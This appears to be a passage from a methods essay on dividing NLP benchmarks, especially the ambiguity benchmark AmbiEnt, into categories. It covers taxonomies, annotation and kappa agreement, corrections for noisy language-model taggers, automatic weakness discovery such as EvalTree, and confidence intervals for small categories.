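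- *Lexical*: the label depends on a word's meaning. Annotators disagreed on whether a place that holds 40,000 people holds "many".
- *Implicature*: the label depends on something merely suggested, such as "some" suggesting "not all".
- *Presupposition*: the hypothesis concerns something the premise takes for granted. "What changed?" assumes that something did, but only 20 of 100 people thought it contradicted "Nothing changed", and 76 chose neutral.
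- *Probabilistic enrichment*: the hypothesis is likely but not certain. After a remark that something is absurd, "Sir James nodded again", and 63 of 100 people concluded that he agreed.
- *Imperfection*: a typo or a fragment makes the sentence hard to understand.

These explain disagreement well, but not all of them are types of ambiguity in AmbiEnt's sense. The sentence about Sir James has one clear meaning, and people differ only on how much to infer from a nod. Reusing this list to sort ambiguous sentences would mix the ability to recognise several meanings with the ability to judge how likely something is.

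The lists can also be compared by what they do with the same phenomenon:

| List | Joint or separate action | Unclear reference | Vagueness | Suggested meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | No separate type | Coreference | Discarded | Pragmatic |
| Li and colleagues | Collective/distributive | Coreferential | No type | Implicative |
| Saparina and Lapata | Scope | No type | Vagueness | No type |
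| Zhang and colleagues | No named category | Semantic | No named category | Left out |
| Jiang and de Marneffe | No type | Unclear guidelines | Lexical | Implicature |

For Jiang and de Marneffe, the problem of reference is whether the premise and hypothesis are about the same person or event, which clearer instructions could settle. In the other lists, the problem is with pronouns, though all the lists use "coreference" or a similar term. Scores for "lexical" or "scope" ambiguity from different benchmarks should therefore not be compared until someone has checked the definitions.

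### Does a better taxonomy help a model?

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is Not Ambiguity*, tested whether the choice of taxonomy affects how well a model detects ambiguous queries. They argue that a query is ambiguous only if its valid answers conflict. By this definition, "What is the capital of Georgia?" is ambiguous because Tbilisi and Atlanta can't both be right under one reading, but "Where is the Colosseum?" is not, since Rome, Italy and Europe are all correct. Their taxonomy divides ambiguous queries into those that are visibly incomplete or garbled ("what is the") and those that take knowledge to recognise as ambiguous (the Georgia question). It divides unambiguous queries by whether the possible answers are limited or open-ended.

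In the test they kept the prompt fixed and swapped in different taxonomies: their own, CLAMBER's and two from 2025. They measured success with F1, a score from 0 to 100 that is high only if a model finds most of the queries of a given kind and seldom mislabels others as that kind. With Qwen2.5-14B, their taxonomy scored 75 on ambiguous queries, while the others scored 66 to 70. The gap was wider on unambiguous queries, where theirs scored 65 and the others 17 to 37. With the older LLaMA-2-7B, both 2025 taxonomies scored 65 on ambiguous queries and 0 on unambiguous ones. The model almost certainly labeled every query ambiguous, which would produce these scores because about half the queries are ambiguous.

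A likely reason is that the other taxonomies mostly list ways for a query to be ambiguous, so a model that looks for a match will usually find one. Lee and colleagues point out that "How should I organize my desk?" fits both the "what" and "whom" categories in CLAMBER, although any sensible advice would answer it.

The comparison favoured Lee and colleagues' own taxonomy, however. They labelled the test queries themselves by their own definition, and changed 206 labels in one source dataset from ambiguous to unambiguous. Two-thirds of the ambiguous queries are incomplete or garbled, and CLAMBER and one of the other taxonomies have no category for these. Both models are also long out of date. The results do show that a taxonomy is more useful for detection when it defines what is *not* ambiguous. They are little help in choosing types for a breakdown, because Lee and colleagues put nearly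 all well-formed ambiguous queries in one category, whether the problem is a name, a date or a word.

### What makes a good category

A category is worth having if its items pose a distinct challenge, which is the standard Li and colleagues used. At the design stage, a plausible reason to expect the challenge to be distinct is enough.

Which types of ambiguity count as distinct depends on the task and the language. Saparina and Lapata put phrases, relative clauses and adjectives in one attachment category because they lead to similar database queries, though a grammarian might separate them. *LaViSA* (2026), a benchmark of ambiguity in language and images, started from seven existing categories and dropped "fairness", which covered captions that leave out an attribute of an object and mattered only for generating pictures. *Trick or Neat* (2025) has a category for words that sound alike,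 which is important for speech and jokes but would be of little use in AmbiEnt. *Uncovering the Fragility of Trustworthy LLMs through Chinese Textual Ambiguity* (2025) follows Chinese linguistics in separating words with several unrelated meanings, words with several related meanings and words that can be different parts of speech. Liu and colleagues note that ambiguous word endings are rare in AmbiEnt but very common in Turkish and Finnish. A translated benchmark may therefore need different categories.

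Annotators also have to be able to apply the category. Jiang and de Marneffe discuss the premise "Then he sobered" with the hypothesis "He was drunk". "Sober" may have separate meanings for alcohol and other drugs, or it may have one meaning and the sentence just doesn't specify the substance. They admit that these possibilities are hard to tell apart, and sensibly put both in the lexical category. Designers who want to separate two types should first check that people can tell them apart. Lee and colleagues did this with 150 queries, and two of them agreed 88% of the time.

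AmbiEnt's rewrites make the annotator's job easier. The same "sobered" pair has two rewrites there, one in which he sobered after drinking alcohol and one in which he became more sensible. Annotators can tag the difference between the rewrites instead of searching the whole sentence for possible ambiguities.

It is a mistake to define a category by what models get wrong. CLAMBER's "unfamiliar" category comes close, since it consists of queries about things the model doesn't know. Under that definition, an item would leave the category as soon as a newer model learned the fact, so the category could never show progress. The category would also contain different items for different models, so their scores couldn't be compared. Zhang and colleagues avoided these problems in practice by using invented entities that no model could know. "Queries about invented entities" would have been the better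 definition, because anyone can apply it without testing a model.

Even when a category's definition is neutral, a model can influence which items end up in it. Most of AmbiEnt's items passed a filter that kept sentence pairs for which a small NLI model's predictions were uncertain. Its scopal items are therefore not a random sample of scopal ambiguities, and may be harder than usual for similar models.

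Categories should be narrow enough to be informative but broad enough to include a useful number of test items. AmbiEnt's pragmatic type has nearly half of all the tags, so its score would be almost as uninformative as a total. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (2025), a test of how chatbots handle unclear requests, has an even broader category called "linguistic", which combines word meaning and sentence structure. Only two of 105 tags are figurative, which suggests that AmbiEnt has about a dozen figurative cases, too few to reveal much about a model. Dividing the roughly 580 ambiguous items among eleven types would leave an average of about 53 per type, and far fewer for the rare ones.

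Designers can avoid choosing one level of detail by arranging the types in two levels. Annotators tag each item with a narrow type, and whoever reports the results merges narrow types with too few items into broad ones. Jayaweera and Dorr's four groups could serve as the broad types for the eleven narrow ones. Annotators tag the narrow types first because splitting a broad type later would require someone to read its items again.

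### One tag or several

Even with a good list of categories, some items seem to belong in two of them. One item in the 2024 paper has the premise "The new software is also available in a Spanish-language version" and the hypothesis "This is the only software available in a Spanish-language version". If "also" means in addition to older software, the hypothesis is false and the label is contradiction. If it means in addition to other languages, the hypothesis may or may not be true and the label is neutral.

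In their table, Li and colleagues label this item only as presuppositional, though automatic text extraction from the PDF can run the labels of neighbouring rows together and make it appear idiomatic and implicative as well. Presuppositional is the best fit because "also" presupposes that something else is available, and the two rewrites differ only in what that is. The item isn't idiomatic, because no phrase in it has both a figurative and a literal meaning. It isn't implicative either, because the dispute is over what "also" presupposes, not whether the speaker is hinting at something more.

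Scopal is a stronger alternative, since "also" arguably applies either to "the new software" or to "a Spanish-language version", and the 2023 definition of scopal ambiguity included the scope of modifiers. Under the 2023 rules the item would have counted as pragmatic, because that type came earlier in the fixed order. A rule for ties is the right way to handle one ambiguity with two possible descriptions, because giving it two tags would suggest that the sentence poses two challenges.

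Two tags are appropriate when an item really contains two ambiguities. In 6.9% of AmbiEnt's ambiguous items, both the premise and the hypothesis are ambiguous, and a single sentence can also have two ambiguous parts. Giving such an item only one tag would hide an ambiguity that could have caused a model's mistake.

The cost is that the category weights no longer add up to 1. One remedy is to divide each item equally among its tags. If item i has m_i tags, it counts as 1/m_i of an item in each of its categories. Let x_i be 1 if the model answers it correctly and 0 otherwise. Then category c has

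n_c = Σ 1/m_i items and an accuracy of a_c = (Σ x_i/m_i) / n_c

where both sums run over the items with tag c. Since the parts of each item add up to one whole item, the n_c add up to N, and the aggregate score is again Σ (n_c/N) × a_c.

Dividing items between their tags fixes the arithmetic but doesn't show which ambiguity caused a mistake. Suppose 40 items have the scopal tag and 10 of them also have the lexical tag. A model gets those 10 wrong because it misreads the ambiguous word, and answers the other 30 correctly. Its scopal accuracy is 30/40, or 75%, if every item counts fully, and 30/35, or about 86%, if each item with two tags counts as half an item under each. Only the 30 items with no other ambiguity give the true figure of 100%.

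For a breakdown meant to explain errors, it is therefore better to record every ambiguity, compute category scores from items with a single tag, and report items with several tags as a separate group. In the AmbiEnt sample, 100 items had about 105 tags, so at most about five items would fall into that group.

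## Assigning items to categories, by hand or with a model

Even well-chosen categories give poor results if items are tagged incorrectly. A few mistakes can hide half of a real gap in scores, especially when the category is rare. Tagging by hand is usually the most reliable method, but it is slow, so researchers also use language models to tag items and sometimes to propose the categories.

### Tagging by hand

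The work starts with written definitions. For each category, annotators need a test they can apply to a sentence, a clear example, and a similar-looking example that belongs elsewhere. The test for scopal ambiguity might be whether the two readings differ only in which of two expressions applies first. "Every student read two poems" passes this test, but "The students wrote a paper" fails because its readings differ in whether the students worked together. The guidelines also need a rule for items that fit more than one category equally well and an "other" tag for items that fit none.

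Two annotators then try the guidelines on a few dozen items and discuss every disagreement. This pilot should turn up types that are hard to tell apart, as with the sentences about Norway and the gold fork. The designers can then sharpen the definitions or merge the types before full tagging begins. They should add extra examples of rare types to the pilot, since 50 random ambiguous items from AmbiEnt would contain about one figurative case.

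In the main round, the two annotators work separately, without seeing each other's tags or, as in the registry study, any model's answers. They then discuss their disagreements, or a third person decides. They should calculate their agreement before this step and leave out the pilot items, which they have already discussed. Keeping the original tags also lets others check later whether a result depends on the disputed items.

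Results can change a lot depending on who tags the items. *AraCrypto-ML* (2026) sorts Arabic Facebook posts about cryptocurrency by purpose, such as promotion or education. A model tagged the posts, and two people tagged a subset so that the researchers could correct for the model's mistakes. The estimated share of all posts that were educational was 12.7% using the first person's tags, 24.0% using the second person's, and 19.5% using the final reference tags. The first person tagged 144 posts as "other/unclear", compared with 77 in the final reference tags. Clearer guidance on when to use that tag might have removed much of the difference.

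### Measuring agreement

The percentage of items on which two annotators agree makes rare categories look better than they are. Suppose that two people decide whether each of 100 items is scopal:

| | Second annotator: scopal | Second annotator: not scopal |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator: scopal | 4 | 3 |
| First annotator: not scopal | 3 | 90 |

They agree on 94 items. But each of them used the scopal tag seven times, and two people who each gave it to seven items at random would agree on about 87. *Cohen's kappa* measures how much of the possible improvement over chance the annotators achieved:

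κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, 0.94, and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. By chance, both would say "scopal" with probability 0.07 × 0.07 and "not scopal" with probability 0.93 × 0.93, so p_e = 0.87. Kappa is 0.07/0.13, or 0.54, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The registry study's 92% agreement gives a much higher kappa, 0.89, because people choosing among six categories agree less often by chance.

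*Fleiss' kappa* applies the same formula to three or more annotators but calculates observed and chance agreement differently. Observed agreement is the share of annotator pairs who agree on an item, averaged over all items. Chance agreement is the sum of the squares of each tag's overall share. Suppose three people sort ten items as lexical or scopal. They all choose lexical for six items and scopal for two, and they split two to one on the other two, once in each direction. On each split item, one of the three pairs agrees, so observed agreement is (8 + 2/3)/10 = 0.87. Of the 30 tags, 21 are lexical and 9 are scopal, so chance agreement is 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. Kappa is 0.68.

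A single kappa for the whole taxonomy is dominated by the common categories, just as an aggregate score is. Annotators can instead calculate kappa for each category by treating every tag as a yes or a no, as in the table above. They should also publish the counts. In that table, the two annotators used the scopal tag on ten different items between them and agreed on only four, which is easier to interpret than a kappa of 0.54. The counts also show how fragile that kappa is, since it would have been 0.64 if the second annotator had accepted one more of the first annotator's scopal items. The registry study re-sorted only about 23 questions, probably too few for a useful kappa on any of its smaller categories.

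### How wrong tags shrink a gap

Experts can tag a dataset of AmbiEnt's size by hand, but not a collection of several hundred thousand items. A language model given the written definitions can tag such a collection cheaply. Its overall accuracy is a poor guide to how accurately it tags a rare category, though the overall figure often sounds adequate. For example, the tagger behind BenchHub, a large collection of benchmark items, is 87.1% accurate on subject.

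Take a benchmark with 50 rare items, on which the tested model scores 50%, and 950 others, on which it scores 90%. The tagger finds 90% of the rare items and wrongly gives the rare tag to 5% of the others. On average, the items end up as follows:

| | Rare items | Other items | Total | Tested model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged as rare | 45 | 47.5 | 92.5 | 70.5% |
| Tagged as other | 5 | 902.5 | 907.5 | 89.8% |

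The tagger labels 94.75% of the items correctly, but more than half of those it tags as rare are ordinary. These mislabeled items raise the measured score of the rare category from 50% to 70.5% and shrink the gap between rare and ordinary items from 40 points to 19. A tagger that never used the rare tag would be 95% accurate, slightly better than this one.

The general formula needs three quantities: r, the share of rare items that the tagger finds; f, the share of other items that it wrongly tags as rare; and w, the rare category's true share of the benchmark. Among the items with the rare tag, the share that really are rare is

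P = r w / (r w + f (1 − w))

and among the items without it, the share that are rare after all is

Q = (1 − r) w / ((1 − r) w + (1 − f)(1 − w))

Each reported score is a mixture of the two true scores, a_rare and a_other:

score of items tagged rare = P × a_rare + (1 − P) × a_other

score of items tagged other = Q × a_rare + (1 − Q) × a_other

Subtracting the first line from the second gives

reported gap = (P − Q) × (a_other − a_rare)

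In the example P is 0.486 and Q is 0.006, so the reported gap is 48% of the true one.

Reducing false alarms would improve such a tagger more than catching the rare items it misses. If it found every rare item but still mistagged 5% of the others, the reported gap would be 20.5 points, hardly better than before. If it mistagged only 1% of the others but still missed a tenth of the rare items, the gap would be 33 points. The error in the gap also depends on how rare the category is. With the original tagger and 500 items in each group, the reported gap would be 34 points.

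The formula assumes that the tagger's mistakes are unrelated to how hard an item is for the tested model. That may be wrong when the tagger and the tested model are both language models. The five rare items that the tagger misses could be subtle ones that the tested model also gets wrong. Then all 25 rare items that the tested model got right would be among the 45 that the tagger found, and the category's reported score would rise to 73%.

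### Correcting the scores with a hand-checked sample

For a benchmark of 1,000 items, the best remedy is for a person to read the 92 or so items that the tagger marked as rare and remove the ordinary ones. This takes a small part of the work of tagging everything by hand, and it leaves about 45 real cases, with a score close to 50%. The five rare items the tagger missed are harder to find, because a random 100 of the items it didn't mark would more likely than not include none of them.

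When there are too many tagged items to read, annotators can estimate P by checking a random sample of them and Q by checking a random sample of the rest. Dividing the reported gap by P − Q then estimates the true gap, here 19.2/0.481, or 40 points. If the same items are difficult for both the tagger and the tested model, as with the five subtle ones, the correction recovers only 34 points.

A related formula corrects the size of a category. The tagger in the example puts 9.25% of the items in the rare category, though its true share is 5%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the derivation for labels made by language models. The reported share p includes the rare items found and the other items mistagged, so p = r w + f (1 − w), and solving for w gives

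w = (p − f) / (r − f)

The corrected share here is (0.0925 − 0.05)/0.85, or 5%. Statisticians call this correction the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper. In *AraCrypto-ML* it reduced the estimated share of promotional posts from 23.9% to 15.0%, so anyone using the model's tags alone to decide which categories needed more examples would have been misled.

Unlike P and Q, r and f don't depend on how common the category is. The hand-checked sample can therefore have a different mix of categories from the benchmark, so annotators can include extra items from rare categories. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) tested this by varying the mix, and the average error of the Rogan–Gladen estimator stayed below 0.007. The paper's preferred method, which usually needs fewer hand labels, was off by as much as 0.14.

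The extra items still have to resemble the real ones. Textbook examples of scopal ambiguity are probably easier to recognise than those in AmbiEnt's machine-written sentences, so a sample full of them would overstate the tagger's accuracy. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) warns that error rates from a convenience sample can make the correction wrong. A similar doubt applies to *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), where GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of comments from scientific reviews made similar points. On 164 pairs labelled by people, it found 61 of the 70 similar pairs and wrongly flagged 3 of the other 94. The researchers used these rates to correct results for 65,704 pairs, including pairs in which humans wrote both comments. The hand-labelled sample contained no such pairs, and the paper acknowledges that the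 rates might not hold for them.

Small samples are a more common problem. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), the estimate of f for one film catalogue depended on three hand-labelled items, and three of the four corrected percentages came out below zero. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) corrected a difference between two experimental conditions from 11.3 points to 3.2, but with only 48 hand-checked cases per condition, the true difference could have been anywhere from −14.6 to 19.7 points. A weak tagger magnifies sampling errors because the formula divides by r − f, which is small when the tagger is weak. If r − f is 0.44, as in one test in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, an error of 2 points in p becomes 4.5 points in the corrected share.

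*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes an alternative that avoids this division. The method starts with the category's share of the hand-checked sample. It then compares the share of items the tagger puts in that category on the full benchmark and on the sample, and adjusts the estimate by a multiple of the difference. If the tagger used a rare tag more often in the sample than elsewhere, the sample probably had too many rare items, and the estimate goes down. The sample has to be random, so annotators can't fill it with rare items.

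### Letting the benchmark supply the categories

A model can also propose the categories. In *EvalTree* (2025), Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe a method that turns any benchmark into a tree of skills, with broad skills near the top and narrow ones below. It has four stages:

1. *Describe.* A language model reads each item with its correct answer and writes a phrase naming the specific skill required, without mentioning the item's content.
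2. *Embed.* Another model converts each phrase into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that phrases with similar meanings have similar numbers.
3. *Cluster recursively.* An algorithm divides the phrases into between two and ten groups, choosing the number that gives the most compact and well-separated groups. It then divides each group in the same way, and stops when no division separates the items well.
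4. *Summarise.* Working from the bottom of the tree upwards, a language model writes a description of each group that covers all the groups inside it.

The method uses the tested model's answers only after building the tree, to calculate the model's accuracy for every group. On MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics, GPT-4o mini scored 75.1% on calculating combinations and arrangements but 49.1% on analysing geometric relationships with trigonometry.

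To pick out weaknesses, the user sets an accuracy threshold τ, and a *binomial test* checks each group against it. Suppose a group has n items and the model answered k of them correctly. If its true accuracy were τ, the probability of getting k or fewer right would be

Σ C(n, i) × τ^i × (1 − τ)^(n − i), for i from 0 to k

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from n. The group passes the test as a weak one if this probability is below 5%. With a threshold of 60%, a model that gets 16 of 40 items right has a probability of just under 1%, so the group is weak. The smallest groups that the method considers have five items, and at this threshold the model would have to get all five wrong.

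The method lists a weak group only if each of its immediate subgroups with at least 20 items is also weak. For example, if a model does badly on algebra overall but well on basic arithmetic operations, the method moves down the tree and may list only abstract algebra. Once it lists a group, it skips that group's subgroups, so no item counts towards two weaknesses. It does not correct for testing many groups at once, so it may list some groups by chance.

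### How well the discovered weaknesses hold up

Zeng and colleagues compared EvalTree with two earlier methods. TextDiff prompts a language model to list 20 possible weaknesses based on 50 items that the tested model got wrong and 50 that it got right. QualEval has a model write a flat list of 20 skills and rate how relevant each is to every item. QualEval then assigns every item to two skills. Both methods report the skills with the lowest accuracy.

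In the first comparison, the researchers used each method to look for weaknesses in 4,000 MATH problems, then checked the model's accuracy on another 1,000. They did the same with 10,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, but measured how often a judge preferred one small model's answers to another's. On both benchmarks, scores were lowest on the weaknesses EvalTree identified. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, scored 48.7% on the MATH test items overall. TextDiff listed matrices and determinants as a weakness, but the model scored 60% on them. It scored 16.7% on one of EvalTree's entries, polynomial equations and their complex roots. Some of these percentages are based on very few items.

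To test whether the methods find all the weaknesses, the researchers needed a model whose weaknesses they already knew, so they simulated one. They wrote down ten weaknesses for each benchmark. In one simulation the imaginary model had a 70% chance of solving an ordinary MATH problem and a 14% chance if the problem involved one of the ten weaknesses. With each method listing ten weaknesses, the results were:

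| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvalTree | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| TextDiff | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| QualEval | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.52 |

Precision is roughly the share of items under the listed weaknesses that involved a real weakness, recall is the share of items affected by a real weakness that the list covered, and F1 combines the two. QualEval covered nearly everything because its skills were so broad, such as solving equations in general. EvalTree identified the use of Vieta's formulas, which relate a polynomial's roots to its coefficients, and this almost exactly matched one of the planted weaknesses. On WildChat, too, EvalTree beat the other methods' best F1 scores for most list lengths.

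This comparison favours EvalTree somewhat, because many of the planted weaknesses were narrow and a tree is good at finding narrow skills. GPT-4o mini also wrote EvalTree's descriptions and decided, for the scoring, which items involve which skill. The researchers got better evidence by training models on 128 new problems aimed at the listed weaknesses. Problems based on EvalTree's list raised Llama's accuracy on MATH from 48.7% to 52.4%, about 2.5 times the gain from problems on mathematics in general. On DS-1000, a set of Python programming tasks, another model improved from 29.2% to 36.9%. TextDiff's and QualEval's lists helped less. On MATH, QualEval also cost about 8 times as much as EvalTree, and TextDiff about 20 times as much.

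A later comparison, *TIDE* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), was less favourable. It ran these methods on five newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and four benchmarks, looking for weaknesses in 1,500 items from each benchmark and checking them on another 1,500. EvalTree's weak groups scored below the model's total in 18 of 20 cases, but the median difference was only about 3 points. The order of the weaknesses also changed a lot between the two sets of items, with a median correlation of 0.35. This second result is not a fair criticism, because *TIDE* treated the order in which EvalTree lists its groups as a ranking by severity, when EvalTree lists them in the order it reaches them in the tree.

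Chen and colleagues' own method, TIDE, also has a language model propose ways to divide the items, based only on the questions and correct answers. It then uses the tested models' scores to choose among the proposals, preferring divisions that group items with similar results and bring out differences between models. The median difference rose to 9.5 points and the median correlation to 0.90. But the correlation was just as high when they chose among the proposals at random, and it fell to 0.55 when they stopped favouring groups of similar size. The stable order therefore seems to come from avoiding very small groups, which EvalTree could also do with a higher minimum group size. Using the scores did make the weak groups weaker, but it also means that a different set of tested models could lead to different categories.

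### Predefined or discovered categories

There is a reason to expect each predefined category to pose a distinct challenge, and its definition stays the same when the benchmark or the model changes. A lab can therefore track its models' accuracy on scopal ambiguity, for example, for years. This advantage is smaller in practice because researchers keep making new lists of categories, as *Clarifying Ambiguities* (2025) did for user queries. But once a team has settled on definitions, other people can apply them to new data.

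Discovered categories are harder to reuse, because the tree depends on the items and on the models that describe and embed them. New items can be sorted into an old tree, and its weak groups remain fairly informative. In Chen and colleagues' tests, when items from one general knowledge benchmark were sorted into the weak groups found on a related one, scores on those items were 1.6 to 11.7 points below the overall score. A group's position in the tree is less reliable. *PROMPT2BOX* (2026) compared pairs of similar prompts and found that trees built from ordinary embeddings were hardly better than chance at placing the more specific prompt lower down. A tree like EvalTree's also gives each item only one place, even if the item involves two skills. *CRAFT* (2026) avoids this by grouping the separate criteria for marking an answer instead of whole prompts.

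Automatic methods are attractive mainly because they can find problems nobody thought to look for. When Zeng and colleagues applied EvalTree to votes from Chatbot Arena (now LMArena), they found a group of prompts about ethical and sensitive communication on which two weak models, Zephyr-7B and Alpaca 13B, ranked far above GPT-4. About 19.5% of the prompts in this group were toxic, compared with 4.7% across the whole site. When one answer to a prompt in the group was toxic and the other was not, voters preferred the toxic one 87% of the time. GPT-4 was losing votes for refusing such requests, so its low rank came from a flaw in the voting. A list of skills written in advance would probably not have included this category.

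Automatic methods can also produce far more categories than anyone can use. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* compared its method with AutoDetect, an earlier system with 116 fixed categories. For Llama 3.1 8B, the new method confirmed 42 of the 43 weaknesses AutoDetect had found, but reported more than 8,000 others outside AutoDetect's categories, including Spanish verbs expressing necessity. A language model rated between 5% and 35% of the concepts the method tracks in Llama as relevant to any given benchmark, so many of these supposed weaknesses may not matter.

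Predefined types are the better choice for ambiguity. EvalTree labels each item by the skill it requires, and the label for an NLI item might well be "interpreting statements about marriage" or just "judging whether one sentence follows from another". It would probably group sentences by subject, so a scopal ambiguity about schools could end up next to a lexical one about schools. Automatic methods are better used to suggest types that the list has missed. Researchers could run one on half of the items, have a person write definitions for any promising groups, and then ask annotators to tag the other half without seeing the scores. If the model also does poorly on a group's items in the second half, that group should be added to the taxonomy.

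## How many items a category needs

Even when every tag is correct, the score of a small category can be far from the model's real ability. Researchers need about 290 items in each category to tell a score of 70% from one of 80%. Four of the six named ambiguity types in AmbiEnt have an estimated 50 items or fewer.

### Why the usual interval fails

Suppose a model gets 12 of 19 syntactic items right, or 63%. The 19 items are a sample of all the syntactic ambiguities someone could have included. The model's accuracy on that larger set, its true accuracy, may be well above or below 63%. A 95% confidence interval is a range for the true accuracy, calculated from the sample. If researchers drew many samples of 19 items, about 95% of the resulting intervals should contain the true accuracy. The percentage that actually do is the method's *coverage*.

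Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, point out that papers on language models that report intervals mostly use

a ± 1.96 × √(a(1 − a)/n)

Here a is the observed accuracy and n is the number of items. The square root is the standard error, which measures how much the score typically varies from one sample to another. It is multiplied by 1.96 because 95% of a bell curve's area lies within 1.96 standard deviations of the centre. By the central limit theorem (the "CLT" of the title), averages of many independent results closely follow a bell curve, but 19 is a small number of results. The formula also estimates the error in the observed accuracy from the observed accuracy itself.

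If a model answers 12 of 19 items correctly, the 95% confidence interval calculated from the standard error is 41% to 85%, which looks reasonable. With 18 correct, the interval is 85% to 105%, which goes above the maximum possible score. With 19 correct, the standard error is zero and the interval is 100% to 100%, even though 19 items can't prove that the model never makes a mistake. Bowyer and colleagues found both problems in real results from a 20-question tool-use test.

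The *bootstrap*, a popular alternative, has the same weakness. It draws 19 items at random from the original 19, allowing repeats, and does this thousands of times. The interval covers the middle 95% of the resulting scores. If the model got everything right, every resampled score is 100%, so the interval has zero width.

### Two intervals that work

The *Wilson interval* contains every true accuracy θ that is compatible with the observed score. For each candidate θ, it calculates the standard error from θ itself and keeps the candidate if a is within 1.96 standard errors of it. Solving for θ gives

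(a + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n) ± z / (1 + z²/n) × √(a(1 − a)/n + z²/4n²)

where z = 1.96. For 12 out of 19 the first part is 0.609 and the second 0.199, so the interval runs from 41% to 81%. Its centre is 61% instead of 63%, because the formula in effect adds about two right answers and two wrong ones to the data. That small adjustment also keeps the interval between 0 and 100%. For 19 out of 19 it runs from 83% to 100%.

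The *Beta-Bernoulli* method is Bayesian. It starts by treating every accuracy from 0 to 100% as equally likely and updates this with the results. If the model gets k of n items right, the updated distribution of θ is

Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k)

whose density is proportional to θ^k × (1 − θ)^(n − k). The interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of that distribution. For 12 out of 19 the distribution is Beta(13, 8), and the interval is again 41% to 81%.

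The Bayesian version also makes it easy to compare categories. Suppose the model gets 15 of 19 items right in a second category. Researchers can draw a few thousand values from each category's distribution and count how often the second category's value is higher. This happens about 85% of the time, so the second category is probably easier for the model, but there is still about a 15% chance that it isn't.

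### How often the intervals are right

Bowyer and colleagues tested the methods on simulated benchmarks, where they knew the true accuracy. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 100% and generated 200 sets of results for each, at sizes from 3 to 100 items. Even with 100 items, the usual 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals contained it about as often as they should at every size.

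Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, ran a similar test with twelve true accuracies between 2% and 98%. He also drew small random samples from large real benchmarks, treating the score on the full benchmark as the truth. The table gives the coverage of intervals that should contain the truth 95% of the time:

| Method | 15 items, simulated | 15 items, real | 100 items, simulated | 100 items, real |
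|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual interval | 69% | 85% | 91% | 95% |
| Bootstrap | 69% | 86% | 91% | 95% |
| Wilson | 96% | 96% | 95% | 96% |

The 69% figures are worse than most benchmark designers would see, because seven of the twelve simulated accuracies were within 10 points of 0 or 100%. A model with a true accuracy of 98% gets all 15 items right 74% of the time, and each time the usual interval shrinks to exactly 100% and misses the true value. The failure is milder on real data, but a strong model may well be near 100% in a benchmark's easy categories. The Wilson interval is no harder to calculate, so there is little reason to use anything less reliable.

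Arawjo built these results into a free program, evalstats, which uses the Wilson interval for right-or-wrong items and reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items. The cut-off is partly a convention, since a properly calculated interval for nine items is still correct, but too wide for most people to use.

### What AmbiEnt can support

Liu and colleagues tagged 100 of AmbiEnt's roughly 579 ambiguous items by type. The estimates below assume that each type makes up the same share of the whole set as it does of that sample. The last column is the Wilson interval for a model that gets about 70% of the items right.

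| Type | Estimated items | Plausible range | Interval for a score near 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | 259 | 206–314 | 64–75% |
| Lexical | 116 | 78–166 | 61–77% |
| Syntactic | 50 | 26–90 | 56–81% |
| Scopal | 44 | 23–83 | 56–82% |
| Coreference | 17 | 6–47 | 47–87% |
| Figurative | 11 | 3–39 | 43–90% |

The plausible ranges come from applying the Wilson formula to the sample of 105 tags. By this estimate, AmbiEnt could have anywhere from three to nearly forty figurative items. That range is too wide for planning a breakdown, so the first step is to tag all the ambiguous items and count them.

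Small categories are common elsewhere too. FrontierMath, a set of about 300 very hard mathematics problems, has 23 categories, and according to Bowyer and colleagues some contain fewer than three problems. *The Ongiini-Eval-OW Benchmark* (2026) describes a planned translation test in two Namibian languages, with about nine hidden items per phenomenon in each language. The plan is to publish the scores for each phenomenon with intervals and a warning footnote, and to use them only as hints about where a system fails. The official results will come from all 180 hidden items in each language.

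In November 2026, Nikas and colleagues split AmbiEnt by type of ambiguity and kept only the four largest types. They used 80% of the sentence pairs to find patterns inside language models and the other 20% to check them, which left 124 pragmatic, 61 lexical, 22 scopal and 19 syntactic pairs for checking. Every other type would have had fewer than 15, which they considered too few to be reliable.

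They used the 226 pairs to choose one layer of each model to work with, which is a less demanding use than breaking down accuracy. They weighted each type by its number of pairs, so pragmatic ambiguity had 55% of the influence on the choice and syntactic ambiguity had 8%. A bad result on the 19 syntactic pairs would therefore have made little difference to the choice, but it would matter a great deal to somebody who wanted to know how well a model handles syntactic ambiguity.

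### Related items count for less

Even 19 is too high a count of independent pairs, because Nikas and colleagues made a separate pair from each rewrite of an ambiguous sentence. For example, the sentence about the cat hit by a car appears in two pairs, one for each meaning of "I'm afraid". In AmbiEnt, 97.5% of ambiguous sentences have exactly two rewrites, so the 19 pairs probably come from about ten sentences. A model that doesn't detect the ambiguity in the cat sentence will probably fail on both of its pairs, so the second failure adds little evidence.

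If items come in groups of m, and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group, n items are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. With two pairs per sentence and a correlation of 0.5, 19 pairs are worth about 13. If the model always gets both pairs right or both wrong, they are worth 9.5.

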